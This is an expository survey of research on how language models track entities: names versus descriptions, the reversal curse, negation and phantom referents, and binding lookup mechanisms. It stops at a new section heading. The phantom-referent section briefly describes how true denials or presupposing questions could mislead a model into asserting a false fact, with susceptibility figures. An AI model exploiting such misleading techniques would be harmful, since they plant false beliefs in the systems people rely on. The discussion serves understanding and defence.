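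When one name could refer to several things, the models scored about 0.8 to 0.9. In Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 at the start to 0.87 by layer 8. The vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at first, but by layer 8 the surrounding words had separated them. When one thing had several names, the models scored 0.66 to 0.8. They did worst when the names were very different. Llama 2 7B scored 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

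The method probably overstates how well the models do in ordinary use. The researchers gave the model each sentence twice and measured the vectors at the name in the second copy, when the model had already read the whole sentence. In ordinary text that begins "Michael Jordan published a paper on statistics", the vectors at the name cannot reflect the words that follow. If the model retrieves facts about the basketball player there, any correction has to happen at later tokens. The researchers also reduced the vectors to the 20 dimensions that best separated the entities, so the scores show that the information is available but not whether the model uses it.

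Merging two names for the same thing completely would not always be desirable. In *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, Paperno (2026) recalls the philosopher Gottlob Frege's point that people can learn something from "The morning star is the evening star" but not from "The morning star is the morning star", although both names stand for Venus. A model needs to link the two names without treating them as the same in every respect.

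Shared names are a particular problem for obscure people with famous namesakes. The name would probably activate the "known" features, so the model might attribute the famous person's history to the obscure one, or invent an answer when it should have declined. A description that fits only one of them could be a better handle than the name.

### Getting from a description to a name

"A man in a hat" fits too many people to call up any one of them, but a more specific description can call up a name. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, gave three small models descriptions of 200 things named by common nouns, without using the nouns. The models' internal states after the descriptions contained information about the right noun in all nine combinations of model and type of description. Transplanting these states into another prompt also made the noun more likely, but the effect was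 clear only when the transplant covered all the words of the description. Transplanting a single vector halfway through the layers had little effect. If the same holds for people and places, a description calls up its target in a more scattered way than a name does.

A model may also take too many layers to work out whom a description refers to. Cárdenas Piepereit cites a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues of questions in which a model must identify an unnamed person and then recall a fact about that person. The models sometimes identified the person too late, with few layers left to recall the fact. Moving the vector from a later layer back to an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. A name avoids this delay because the early layers can recognise it directly. Models that reason in text can also avoid it by writing out the name before answering.

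### Facts that work in only one direction

Training sometimes leaves a model unable to get from the description to the name. A model that has learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" may be unable to say who directed *A Journey Through Time*. Berglund and colleagues, who invented this example, named the problem the reversal curse in 2023. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test uses only the relation's proper inverse, such as "directed by", since not every sentence of the form "A is B" should be reversible.

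The reversal curse persists under ordinary next-token training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on many facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, and on other facts in only one direction. They then tested the missing direction. They compared ordinary training with two methods that blank out parts of a sentence and have the model fill them in. One is for models that can attend to both earlier and later tokens. The other adapts next-token training by putting the sentence with blanks before the complete one.

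| Test facts | Ordinary training | Blanks before the full sentence | Blanks with two-way attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial relations between 1,000 entities | Near 0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | Near 0% | 16.7% | 60.2% |
| Fictional celebrities | Near 0% | 45.0% | 86.4% |

The last two columns are not cleanly comparable because the researchers used different models for the nonsense words and the celebrities. More importantly, accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets in a variant where they never blanked out the first entity, such as Barrington. A model needs practice at producing the director's name before it can name the director when given the film.

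Even when these training methods succeed, they seem to add a second entry for the reversed fact rather than link existing entries. The models' internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier found no distinctive link between the two, though it would have missed a more complicated one. Other remedies being studied include models that do not generate text strictly from left to right. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) gives a method for standard left-to-right models.

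The reversal curse may seldom show for famous people, because training texts are likely to state the important facts about them in both orders. It should matter more for people who appear in only a few texts. If those texts mostly put the name before the description, the model will be able to recall the facts from the name but not the name from the facts. If they put the description first, the name will be the weaker cue. Names therefore have an advantage here only to the extent that writers put them first.

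### When the text contradicts the training

The curse applies to facts stored in the weights. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that models use information in the current text much more flexibly. The two sources can conflict, as when a web page says that the Space Needle has moved to Tacoma and a user then asks where it is.

The mechanisms described so far suggest how the two compete. At the end of the tower's name, feed-forward networks add information associated with Seattle. Elsewhere in the text, the word "Tacoma" carries a link to the tower, perhaps through a binding ID. When the model answers, some attention heads retrieve the stored fact and others retrieve the new one. Both add to the residual stream at the last token, so the score of each city is roughly a sum:

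score of a city = support from the weights + support from the text + everything else

The city with the higher score is the more likely answer. This sum does not necessarily favor the newer or more trustworthy source. The outcome depends on how strongly training established the old fact, how clearly the text states the new one, and anything else that affects the scores, such as an instruction to rely on the text.

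The experiments on binding and on boxes mostly avoid this conflict, because their texts do not contradict anything the model learned in training. They therefore give little evidence about how strongly a model associates a new claim with a name it already has stored knowledge about. Yona and colleagues' method could test this. If suppressing the Space Needle's neuron made the model more likely to answer "Tacoma", that would show that stored knowledge had been weakening the new claim's effect.

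If this account is right, a false fact is harder to attach to a famous name, at least when the model already has a firm answer. With a made-up company, the model has no stored facts that contradict the text. A half-familiar name could be even easier to exploit, because the model is less likely to respond "I don't know" when it recognizes a name, but has no correct answer from training to compete with the false one.

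## Do models open an entry only when the text introduces something?

A model that keeps entries as Karttunen described should open one for a cake when it reads "Michael baked a cake", but not when it reads "Michael didn't bake a cake". Researchers can test this without examining the model's internals by checking whether it predicts further mentions of the cake.

### Testing with matched sentences

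Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tried this on GPT-3 and four sizes of GPT-2. They gave the models both openings and measured the probability of a continuation that refers back to the cake ("and it was the best thing at the picnic") and of a control in which "it" does not refer to the cake ("and it's not a big deal").

The control is necessary because the openings may differ in how predictable the next words are. If some unrelated continuation is very likely after "Michael baked a cake", every other continuation gets less probability, including the one about the picnic. Schuster and Linzen therefore compared the picnic continuation's share of the two probabilities:

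share = P(picnic) / (P(picnic) + P(control))

Here is an example with made-up probabilities.

| Opening | P(picnic) | P(control) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael baked a cake | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.67 |
| Michael didn't bake a cake | 0.0003 | 0.0027 | 0.10 |

The model passes because the picnic continuation's share is much higher when there is a cake. A direct comparison would count this as a failure, since the continuation is more probable after the denial.

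The test used 16 sets of sentences, each with four contrasts between two openings. All five models passed on nearly every set when the second opening was "Michael didn't bake a cake", "Michael wants to bake a cake" or "Michael failed to bake a cake". They did about as well as chance when the openings were "I know that Michael baked a cake" and "I doubt that Michael baked a cake". People were less consistent on this contrast too. After "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", many preferred to continue with "It is very noisy at night", presumably as a reason for the doubt.

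A model could pass this test just by learning that "it" often refers to nothing after "didn't". The second experiment therefore put both kinds of phrase in one sentence, such as one saying that Mary found a shirt in a shop but "didn't find a hat". A model should then give "The shirt is blue" a higher probability than "The hat is blue". The preference should reverse when the continuation introduces a new item, so "The hat that she tried on didn't fit" should be more probable than the same sentence about a shirt. Schuster and Linzen also swapped the nouns and the order of the clauses, which gave four versions of each opening.

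People got almost all of these right. GPT-3 was above chance on every contrast but did worse than people. The three larger GPT-2 models were above chance on most contrasts with continuations like "The shirt is blue", but did worse with continuations about a new item. The smallest GPT-2 did worst. In 52.3% of cases it preferred the same noun in all four versions, whichever item Mary had found, compared with 7% for GPT-3. Even GPT-3 got all four versions of the negation contrast right only slightly more than half the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

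The researchers also had the two largest models write the next sentence, starting with "The". About a fifth of the references they counted were to the thing the text had not introduced (22.3% for GPT-2 XL and 21.1% for GPT-3). After "Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag", for example, GPT-3 wrote "The bag is not stuffed." These figures probably overstate the error rate, because the student who marked the sentences recorded what each one referred to, not whether the reference was odd. Some openings said that someone wanted a thing, and Karttunen's rules allow the next sentence to say what the person would do with it.

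### The second dog

Zhu and Frank (2024), in *LIEDER*, extended the method to find out which rules the models had learned. They tested four:

- **Existence:** "the dog" needs a dog that the text has introduced.
- **Uniqueness:** "the dog" needs there to be only one.
- **Plurality:** "the dogs" needs there to be more than one.
- **Novelty:** each new "a dog" introduces a new dog.

Together, the rules determine which continuations fit which openings.

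| Opening | "The dog is very cute" | "The dogs are very cute" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog. | Fine | Odd |
| John doesn't own a dog but Mark owns a dog. | Fine | Odd |
| John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too. | Odd | Fine |
| John doesn't own a dog and Mark doesn't own a dog either. | Odd | Odd |

A model that follows all four should give each of the three fine combinations a higher probability than each of the five odd ones, which makes 15 comparisons. Zhu and Frank made these comparisons on five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and two GPT models. The models almost always gave "the dog" a higher probability when someone owned a dog than when nobody did, and "the dogs" a higher probability when there were two dogs than when there were fewer.

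The models had trouble with "the dog" when both men owned one. The phrase should be less probable there than when only John owns a dog, but Llama 3 70B was the only model that got this right more often than chance. People got it right 75% of the time.

Zhu and Frank conclude that the models fail on novelty, meaning they don't reliably treat the second "a dog" as a new dog. Changing the opening to "Mark owns a different dog" improved accuracy, which fits this explanation. If it is right, a model could also put both dogs in one entry and attach a fact about Mark's dog to John's. The same kind of failure could explain why removing one of two pills often made CodeLlama leave out the other.

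But "the dogs" was also most probable for these models after the opening with two dogs, so something in them must register that there is more than one. Zhu and Frank's argument that the models are sensitive to uniqueness is also weak. It relies on the models preferring "the dog" to "the dogs" when there is one dog, which they could do just by being sensitive to the fact that "the dogs" needs several. The models could also be linking "the dog" to the nearest suitable dog. Both models and people preferred "the dog" when the only dog belonged to Mark, who is mentioned second, and Zhu and Frank found a similar effect of distance in Schuster and Linzen's data.

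### Newer models and harder sentences

These results are dated, and similar tests on the strongest models are hard to find. One reason is that such tests need the probabilities a model assigns to given texts. Zhu and Frank could not test OpenAI's newer models because the company's API did not provide these probabilities.

In *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested six models, the newest from the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 families. One test used "Every farmer worked in the field", which should not allow "He dreamed of the harvest" as the next sentence. The Llama models got about 75% of these items right, while people were nearly perfect.

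Models did worse on double negation. "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" implies that there is a cow, so it should allow "It was just away on the meadow". The two Llama 3.1 8B models assigned this continuation a higher probability after the plain denial, "The farmer didn't own a cow". People usually chose correctly. When the researchers added "In fact" to the start of the continuation, most models got the double negation right, but all of them now assigned the continuation a higher probability after the denial than after "The farmer owned a cow". People's preferences stayed the same.

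Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on particular words rather than on sentence structure. The reversal is weaker evidence than it appears, because the score included the probability of "In fact", which is itself an unlikely way to continue after "The farmer owned a cow". A control like Schuster and Linzen's would have helped separate the effect of that phrase from any effect on how the models treat the cow. The original failure on double negation is better evidence that these models don't follow Karttunen's rules consistently.

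Bu, Levine and Zeldes (2025) tested a stronger model in *DiscoTrack*. They marked two phrases in a real document and asked whether both referred to the same thing. To make the task hard, they chose non-matching pairs that had confused a program built for matching references. Given examples, GPT-5 was right 75.4% of the time in English and GPT-4o mini 81.6%, and people beat both on a sample of 30 questions. This suggests that telling a new thing from an old one remained difficult for a leading model in 2025, at least with the simple prompts they used. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is a poor guide to today's best systems.

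### Objects in a story

In August 2026, Drożdż and Heilbron published a test based on short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key in a blue basket, where she notices a photo. She moves the key to a box and then the photo to a bag. The reader has to say where one of the objects ended up. The stories had five levels of difficulty, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

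The task had two versions. In the explicit version, people and models named the place. In the implicit version, people chose between two answers, and the researchers compared the models' probabilities for two continuations. In the key example, the right continuation would have Sophia later take the key out of the box, and the wrong one would have her take it from somewhere else.

The 48 people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. The researchers left out anyone who scored below 50% on a task. Average accuracy was 75.3% on the explicit task and 79.3% on the implicit one. On the explicit task, accuracy fell from 87.2% at the easiest level to 65.0% at the fourth, the hardest that people saw. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

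On the implicit task, accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. Models matched human accuracy at 410 million, far below the size that earlier work with boxes had suggested. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect at every level. The comparison with people favours the models because a transformer can attend to every word of the story as it answers, while people had to remember it.

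Further training to follow instructions improved OLMo 2 models on the explicit task by up to 52.4 percentage points. It didn't help on the implicit task, where the smallest model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that the ability exists before this training, which mainly teaches the model to use it when answering questions. A low score on direct questions may therefore underestimate what a model can track.

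They also replaced the objects with invented words, such as "rint" for "ring" and "kel" for "key", or with things that don't belong in a drawer, such as a volcano or happiness. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original. The models could therefore keep track of a thing they had learned nothing about in training, and were not guessing from where keys usually go.

### Two ways to pass

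A model could prefer "The shirt is blue" because it has an entry for Mary's shirt and none for the hat. Or it could keep no entries, attend back to "shirt" and "hat" when it needs a noun, and give less weight to "hat" because of the nearby "didn't".

The tidying stories leave the same question open. In Drożdż and Heilbron's examples, the correct place is always the last one named in the last sentence that mentions the object. A model could find that sentence when asked where the object is, without having updated anything while reading the story. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results which method a model uses. The stories also contain no statements that something doesn't exist, so they test whether a model can follow an object but not whether it opens entries it shouldn't.

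Schuster and Linzen call passing their test necessary but not sufficient for humanlike tracking. Failures are a little more informative. If small changes in wording change which things a model can refer back to, the model is not applying Karttunen's rules reliably, though it could still have entries and open them by a cruder rule.

Activation patching could provide better evidence. In "Mary didn't find a hat", the negation comes before "hat", so the vector at "hat" could already mark the hat as absent. An experimenter could replace that vector with the one from "Mary found a hat". If the model then continued the text as though the hat existed, it must have recorded the hat's status by the time it processed that word.

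### Phantom referents

Given a text in which Chris failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 wrote about the bag as if the text had introduced one. An entry that a model opens for something the text says does not exist can be called a phantom referent. It is uncertain whether GPT-3 opened such an entry, because it may just have repeated a recent word.

A Dutch experiment helps separate the two. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how unexpected the last "apple" was for ten models, including Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in stories ending "Next morning, Megan again ate an apple." The table gives the order of the results, with the details translated into English.

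| What Megan did before | Surprise at "apple" |
| --- | --- |
| Ate a yellow apple, did not eat a green apple | Lowest |
| Ate a yellow apple, did not eat a green pear | Second lowest |
| Ate a yellow pear, did not eat a green apple | Second highest |
| Ate a yellow pear, did not eat a green pear | Highest |

In the last two stories, Megan has not eaten an apple before, so "again" makes no sense. Yet the models' surprisal was lower when the text had mentioned an apple she didn't eat. People show a similar effect in their eye movements as they read.

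Repetition could explain this difference. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that models give a higher probability to words that have already appeared in the prompt, even random ones. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found the same for whole sentences, including false ones, in 26 models, though the effect was weaker in larger models. But repetition cannot explain the difference between the second and third stories. Both mention one apple, and the denied apple is closer to the end, yet it helps less than the one Megan ate. The denial therefore reduced the apple's influence but did not remove it completely.

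Research on negation in models suggests why. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the right answer to a wrong one, such as "bird", only 45% to 58% of the time. But adding the negation moved their preference in the right direction in 95% to 98% of cases. Restricting attention in the later layers raised accuracy to 64% to 69%, so some attention heads there had been promoting the wrong answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that heads that support the original answer attend to it less when the prompt negates it. In both accounts, the negation competes with the word's usual influence.

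Something similar happens when the user tells a model to avoid a topic. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept the model had to suppress was harder to detect in its internal states than one the text mentioned, but far easier to detect than one that was absent. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found that forbidden concepts could rebound, and that the rebound was stronger after longer or related text.

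A phantom referent could let someone mislead a model with text that is entirely true. A web page could truthfully deny that a company had recalled a product, and the model might later write about "the recall". A filter for false claims would not flag the page. But these experiments measured word predictions, mostly in small models, and none tested whether a software agent would act on something that a text had denied.

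An attacker may do better by taking the false claim for granted, as in "When does the recall end?" A model that accommodates the claim will answer as though there were a recall. Some models are much easier to mislead this way than others. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), as questions presupposed a claim more strongly, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 44.9% for GPT-OSS 20B without reasoning, from 73.3% to 68.4% for GPT-5 Mini with medium reasoning, and only from 68.2% to 67.3% for Qwen 3 8B with reasoning.

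The tests of denial all use common nouns, such as "cake", "dog" and "apple", for the thing denied. A name should open an entry even under negation, so with "Acme is not our supplier" the mistake would be to record Acme as the supplier. None of these experiments tested for this kind of false link on a legitimate entry.

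## Is an entity looked up by its order, by its word or by a direct pointer?

If a model wrongly records Acme as the supplier, the mistake matters only when a later question makes the model retrieve that record. The experiments on binding IDs suggest that the model retrieves it by order. If Acme was the third company in the text, a question that mentions Acme makes the model look up the fact about the third company. The name is then needed only to find the number. If the model instead searches for the word "Acme", the exact wording matters until the model answers.

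### Three ways to find Tim's tea

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger compared three ways of looking up an entity. Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale", "Joe loves jam", "Pete loves pie" and "Tim loves tea", and is then asked "What does Tim love?" Before the model can answer, the vector at the last token has to contain information that identifies which word to fetch.

- In the positional mechanism, this is a place in the order, "the fourth pair". The model fetches the food or drink from that pair.
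- In the lexical mechanism, it is the word in the question, "Tim". The model fetches whatever the text links to that word.
- In the reflexive mechanism, it is a pointer to the answer's own word, "tea". The model follows the pointer to that word in the text.

The pointer looks redundant, since a model that can point to "tea" seems to have the answer already. It becomes necessary when the question runs the other way, as in "Who loves tea?" For a search by word to work here, the vector at "Tim" would have to contain "tea". It cannot, because attention only looks leftward and "tea" comes after "Tim". *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point but adds that the earlier word can still serve as an address, which a later token links to the new fact. The pointer works in this way:

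1. As the model processes the list, attention copies a pointer to "Tim" into the vector at "tea".
2. The "tea" in the question attends back to the "tea" in the list and picks up the pointer.
3. The last token gets the pointer from the question and uses it to find "Tim".

The researchers tested the second step by giving the model a list of objects in boxes and asking what was in a certain box. When they stopped the box's letter in the question from attending to the same letter in the list and the token after it, accuracy fell to 6%. When they instead asked which box an object was in, and stopped the object's word in the question from attending to any object or box in the list, the model was still right 90% of the time. The model could mostly answer that question by carrying the object's word forward and searching the list for it.

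### One patch, four possible answers

In ordinary text, all three mechanisms give the same answer, so the researchers needed a case where their answers differ. They wrote a second text of the same form, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They ran the model on this text and copied the vector at the last token, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. They then put that vector into the run on the first text, where the question is about Tim.

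| Mechanism | What the vector brings from the second text | Answer in the first text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positional | "The second pair" | Jam, which Joe loves |
| Lexical | "Ann" | Ale, which Ann loves |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| None, if the patch has no effect | Nothing the model uses | Tea |

"Pie" is ambiguous, because the model would also say it if the vector already contained the finished answer instead of a pointer. To separate the two, the researchers used second texts whose answer did not occur in the first text, as would be the case if Ann loved cod. If the vector contained the finished answer, the model would say "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to in the first text. The model did not give the new answer, but it did when the researchers patched one layer later, after it had fetched its answer.

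Swapping the vectors at the list items, before the question, gave nearly the same results as swapping them at the last token. So the model seems to store all three kinds of information at the list items as it reads them, which supports the view that it tags things before anyone asks about them.

### Lists of twenty

Most of the results come from lists of 20 groups, where each group is two or three things linked in one clause. The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The ten tasks included musicians and instruments, laboratory experiments, and entries in a Python dictionary. All nine models did at least one of the two main tasks, and Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B did all ten.

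When the order signal pointed to the first or last group, it almost entirely determined the answer. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the word and the pointer had more influence. Which of those two mattered more depended on the answer's position in its clause. In "John performed rock music on the piano", the model would rely mainly on the pointer to find John, mainly on the word to find the piano, and on both to find the kind of music.

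The 20% figure understates the influence of order because it counts only answers from the exact group that the order signal picked out. Many answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms came from nearby groups. The order signal still worked but had become less precise, so a signal for the tenth group also favoured the ninth and eleventh.

The blurring would make sense if the model has to fit every position in the order onto one continuous scale, as Dai and colleagues found. Probes could easily tell the first and last groups from the others but confused the middle ones, especially when there were more groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists to the same number of tokens as a list of 20 groups and the results changed little, so length alone was not the cause.

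This also explains why order seemed to be enough in some earlier studies. With only two or three people in a text, everyone is at an end of the list or next to one. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the order test on Gemma 2 2B and also found that order was reliable at the ends of the list and much weaker in the middle. *Slot Machines* found a similar advantage for first place. Deep into a passage about eight people, its probes on Qwen3 32B could still read the first character's trait, while the traits of most other earlier characters had become harder to read.

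### Adding the signals up

To check whether the three signals are enough to explain the model's answers, the researchers wrote a formula that gives each group a score. Let p, l and r be the groups that the order, the word and the pointer pick out:

score of group i = w_order × N(i; p, σ²) + w_word(l) × [i = l] + w_pointer(r) × [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on group p, and its width σ depends on where p is in the list. The brackets equal 1 if the two groups are the same and 0 otherwise. Order therefore spreads support across the groups around p, while the word and the pointer each support a single group. A further step turns the scores into probabilities.

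The researchers fitted the weights to Gemma 2 2B's answers in the music task, where they had patched the model with every combination of p, l and r. They then compared the formula's probabilities with the model's on combinations they had not used for fitting. In the table, 1 means the two sets of probabilities were identical.

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its clause | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
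| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the word | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without order | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred order only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact order only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The researchers summarise the top row as 95% agreement, which measures how similar the probabilities are, not the share of answers the formula predicted. Removing the word has little effect when the answer comes first in its clause, and removing the pointer has little effect when the answer comes last, as expected from the argument about leftward attention.

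They contrast 0.95 with an average of 0.44 for exact order only, which they call the prevailing view. This comparison makes that view look worse than it is, because a formula that puts all its probability on one group does badly whenever the model spreads its answers. The exact-order formula did worse than treating every group alike. Blurred order alone averages about 0.76, so adding the word and the pointer is still a clear improvement, but a smaller one than the comparison with 0.44 suggests.

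The weights also come from an artificial conflict, since the order and word signals never point to different people in ordinary text. When the researchers made order agree with either the word or the pointer, the model consistently gave the answer those two signals shared. The formula therefore shows which signal the model follows when they conflict, but is weaker evidence of how much the model needs each one when they all agree. Versions for Qwen2.5 7B and for a task about sports fitted about as well, with scores from 0.92 to 0.95.

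### Longer and looser text

In one of two tests with more natural lists, the researchers varied the wording, so that one object might be "stored in" its box while another had "ended up in" its box. The results stayed the same.

In the other, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler between the groups, such as "this is a known fact", up to about 10,000 tokens in total. Gemma 2 2B's behaviour hardly changed at first, even with ten times as much text. With more filler, the word lost influence and order gained a little, although the order signal also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, the order signal carried almost no usable information about groups in the first half of the list, except the first group. The researchers suggest that this may be why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

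This result counts somewhat against the idea that names last. A name would matter most in a search by word, and that was the mechanism that weakened as the text grew longer. But the evidence comes from one small model and one task about objects in boxes, and filler written to mention nothing worth tracking is very different from a real document.

### The same signals in other models

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for the signals inside individual attention heads. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B lists of nine objects in boxes and examined which parts of the query and key vectors make a query match a key.

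To isolate order, they compared boxes that had the same place in the list as the object in the question with boxes that did not. To isolate the word, they made a copy of each text with a different object in place of the one in the question. For example, Box Z held a pen instead of jam, and the question asked about the pen. Order took up two or three dimensions of the space in which keys and queries are compared, and the word usually took up nine or ten. Swapping either part between the right box and a wrong one moved some of the attention to the wrong box. Swapping both moved most of it, while changing random parts of the same size had almost no effect. This is good independent evidence for separate order and word signals, because the method does not depend on patching the last token.

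How much a model relies on the word may depend on its training. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small transformer on text lists of up to eight coloured shapes. It relied almost entirely on order, which worked perfectly for lists of that length but gave 37.2% accuracy on longer ones. The researchers then trained it on pictures, in which the shapes have no natural order, and then on text again. The model switched to matching by content, and accuracy on longer lists rose to 69.5%. Training without pictures, but with gaps between the items to cover a wider range of positions, gave 57.5%.

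They also applied the test from *Mixing Mechanisms* to released Qwen models and measured how strong the word signal was relative to the order signal.

| Generation | Text model | Version also trained on images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

The difference is small in the first two generations, and the versions trained on images had more training of every kind, so the images may not be the cause. Still, the word was already the stronger signal in all three text models. If this pattern holds in larger models, matching by word may matter more in current systems than in the older ones that most binding studies used.

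A model that fails a lookup may also still encode the link. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models lists that paired eight ordinary nouns with eight actions, then asked for the action that went with one noun. They trained probes to read the right action from the vector at the last token. When the models answered wrongly, the probes were right about 32% of the time on average, against 12.5% for guessing among the actions in the list. The probes' answers also changed when the researchers asked about a different noun from the same list.

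In a related task, the researchers pushed the vector towards the action the probe had decoded, without using the correct action as an input. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models. So in some errors, information about the right action had reached the last token but did not determine the answer.

### What work the name does

Whichever mechanism follows, the model first has to match the name in the question to something in the text. Even with the positional mechanism, it needs "Tim" to work out that the question is about the fourth pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* adds that, in the middle of a long list, the model often also uses the word to guide the final search.

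That word doesn't have to be a name. Many of the lists contained no people, and questions about a medicine or a toy produced the same pattern as questions about Mary. The researchers did not compare names with other nouns, so their results give no reason to think that "Acme" works better than "the refinery" if only one refinery occurs in the text. The results suggest that a writer who wants a model to find a fact again should use the same distinctive word each time.

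"By word" is also ambiguous, because the model might search for the string "Ann" or for the person it takes "Ann" to stand for. In all the lists in *Mixing Mechanisms*, words and things matched one to one, so both searches would give the same results. The results would differ if two people shared a name or one person had two names.

### When two entities share a name

Suppose that, in a list of 20 groups, the ninth contains a Julia who loves jam and the twelfth a Julia who loves pie. A search for the word "Julia" matches both, so the formula has two spikes for the word instead of one. The order signal is too blurred in the middle of the list to separate them reliably. The model should therefore mix up the two Julias more often than two people with different names.

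If one of the Julias is at the start or end of the list, she should be easier to single out, as long as the question makes clear which Julia is meant. A second clue, as in "the Julia who plays the piano", should also help. The question "Who loves pie?" wouldn't show whether the model had found the right Julia, since "Julia" is the correct answer either way.

If the model searches for the person rather than the name, it should confuse the two Julias less. The models that Sakata and colleagues studied could distinguish Georgia the country from Georgia the state, but those are famous places and the models had already read the whole sentence. A model has much less information for distinguishing two unknown Julias in near-identical clauses.

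Nobody seems to have run this test with patching, and the closest results concern common nouns. When a text removed one of two pills, CodeLlama often lost both, as it would if it searched by string.

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested software agents on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when there was more than one Alex. The agents always picked the right tool, but those that acted without first checking whom or what the request meant chose the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. That figure also covers mix-ups between dates, accounts and versions of a document. In some tasks, nothing in the request or the records settled which target was right, and any action counted as an error. The study shows that wrong targets are a practical problem, but not that a search by word causes them.

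### When one entity has two names

If a text introduces Robert Hale and the question asks about "Bo", a search for the string "Bo" finds nothing. The researchers created a similar situation by patching in a vector from a question about someone the first text didn't mention, such as "Max". With no match for the word, the model relied on order instead, and its answers scattered around the group that the order signal indicated.

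Order helps less with an ordinary question, because the model also needs a name it can match to find the entity's place in the order. If the text says "Robert Hale, known as Bo", the model can connect the two names, but this takes an extra step. If the text never says so, the model can connect them only if it learned about the person in training. If this is right, switching names should reduce accuracy, most of all for unknown people in the middle of long lists. A description like "the pianist" should cause the same trouble if the text first called him Robert.

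Sakata and colleagues provide the closest evidence from inside a model. Their models did noticeably worse when the names for one thing looked very different. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors for different names of the same thing also came closest to forming one cluster in an early layer, and were less well grouped in later layers. This could make the link between names harder to use, since the lookup happens fairly late (Gemma 2 2B gathers the information for it in layers 16 to 18). But the names referred to well-known things, and the experiment measured clusters rather than answers to questions.

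Search software has a similar preference for exact wording. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that programs that find documents by comparing vectors score a document higher when it uses the same form of a name as the query. For example, a query containing "US" matches a document containing "US" better than one containing "United States". An agent with an external memory could therefore miss a note about Robert before the language model can connect him with Bo.

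### When a name returns much later

When a name is repeated, a search by word matches both mentions. That should help if both come with the same fact, especially if the second is close to the question. If they come with different facts, the model can't tell from the word which is newer. It has to use their order, and lookup by order is unreliable in the middle of a long text.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested the second case. They gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", and asked for the latest value of each. The number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of this number, and most errors were earlier values from the same category.

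The decline also appeared when the input length stayed constant, so it came from competing values and not just from more text. Telling the models to forget the earlier values barely helped. Accuracy fell much less in larger models, and the largest group still had fairly high accuracy at 400 updates.

One would expect this result if the models searched by word and then had trouble choosing among the matches. But Wang and Sun did not look inside the models, so other explanations remain possible. Their test is also extreme, because few documents change a fact about one company hundreds of times. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

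The most important test of whether names still work after a long gap would be simpler. A text would give one fact about a person, not mention them for thousands of tokens, and then refer to them by either name or description. In the filler tests, the word reappeared only in the question, and the researchers never replaced it with a description. Wang and Sun used the same category word every time. Neither study can show whether a name works better than other wording after a long gap.

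## Does a name add anything that a description does not?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a language model keeps track of a named person for longer than a person identified only by a description. The existing evidence is indirect and comes mostly from experiments that replace one name with another. A few other experiments hide a name or test recall of things that were never named.

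### Swapping one name for another

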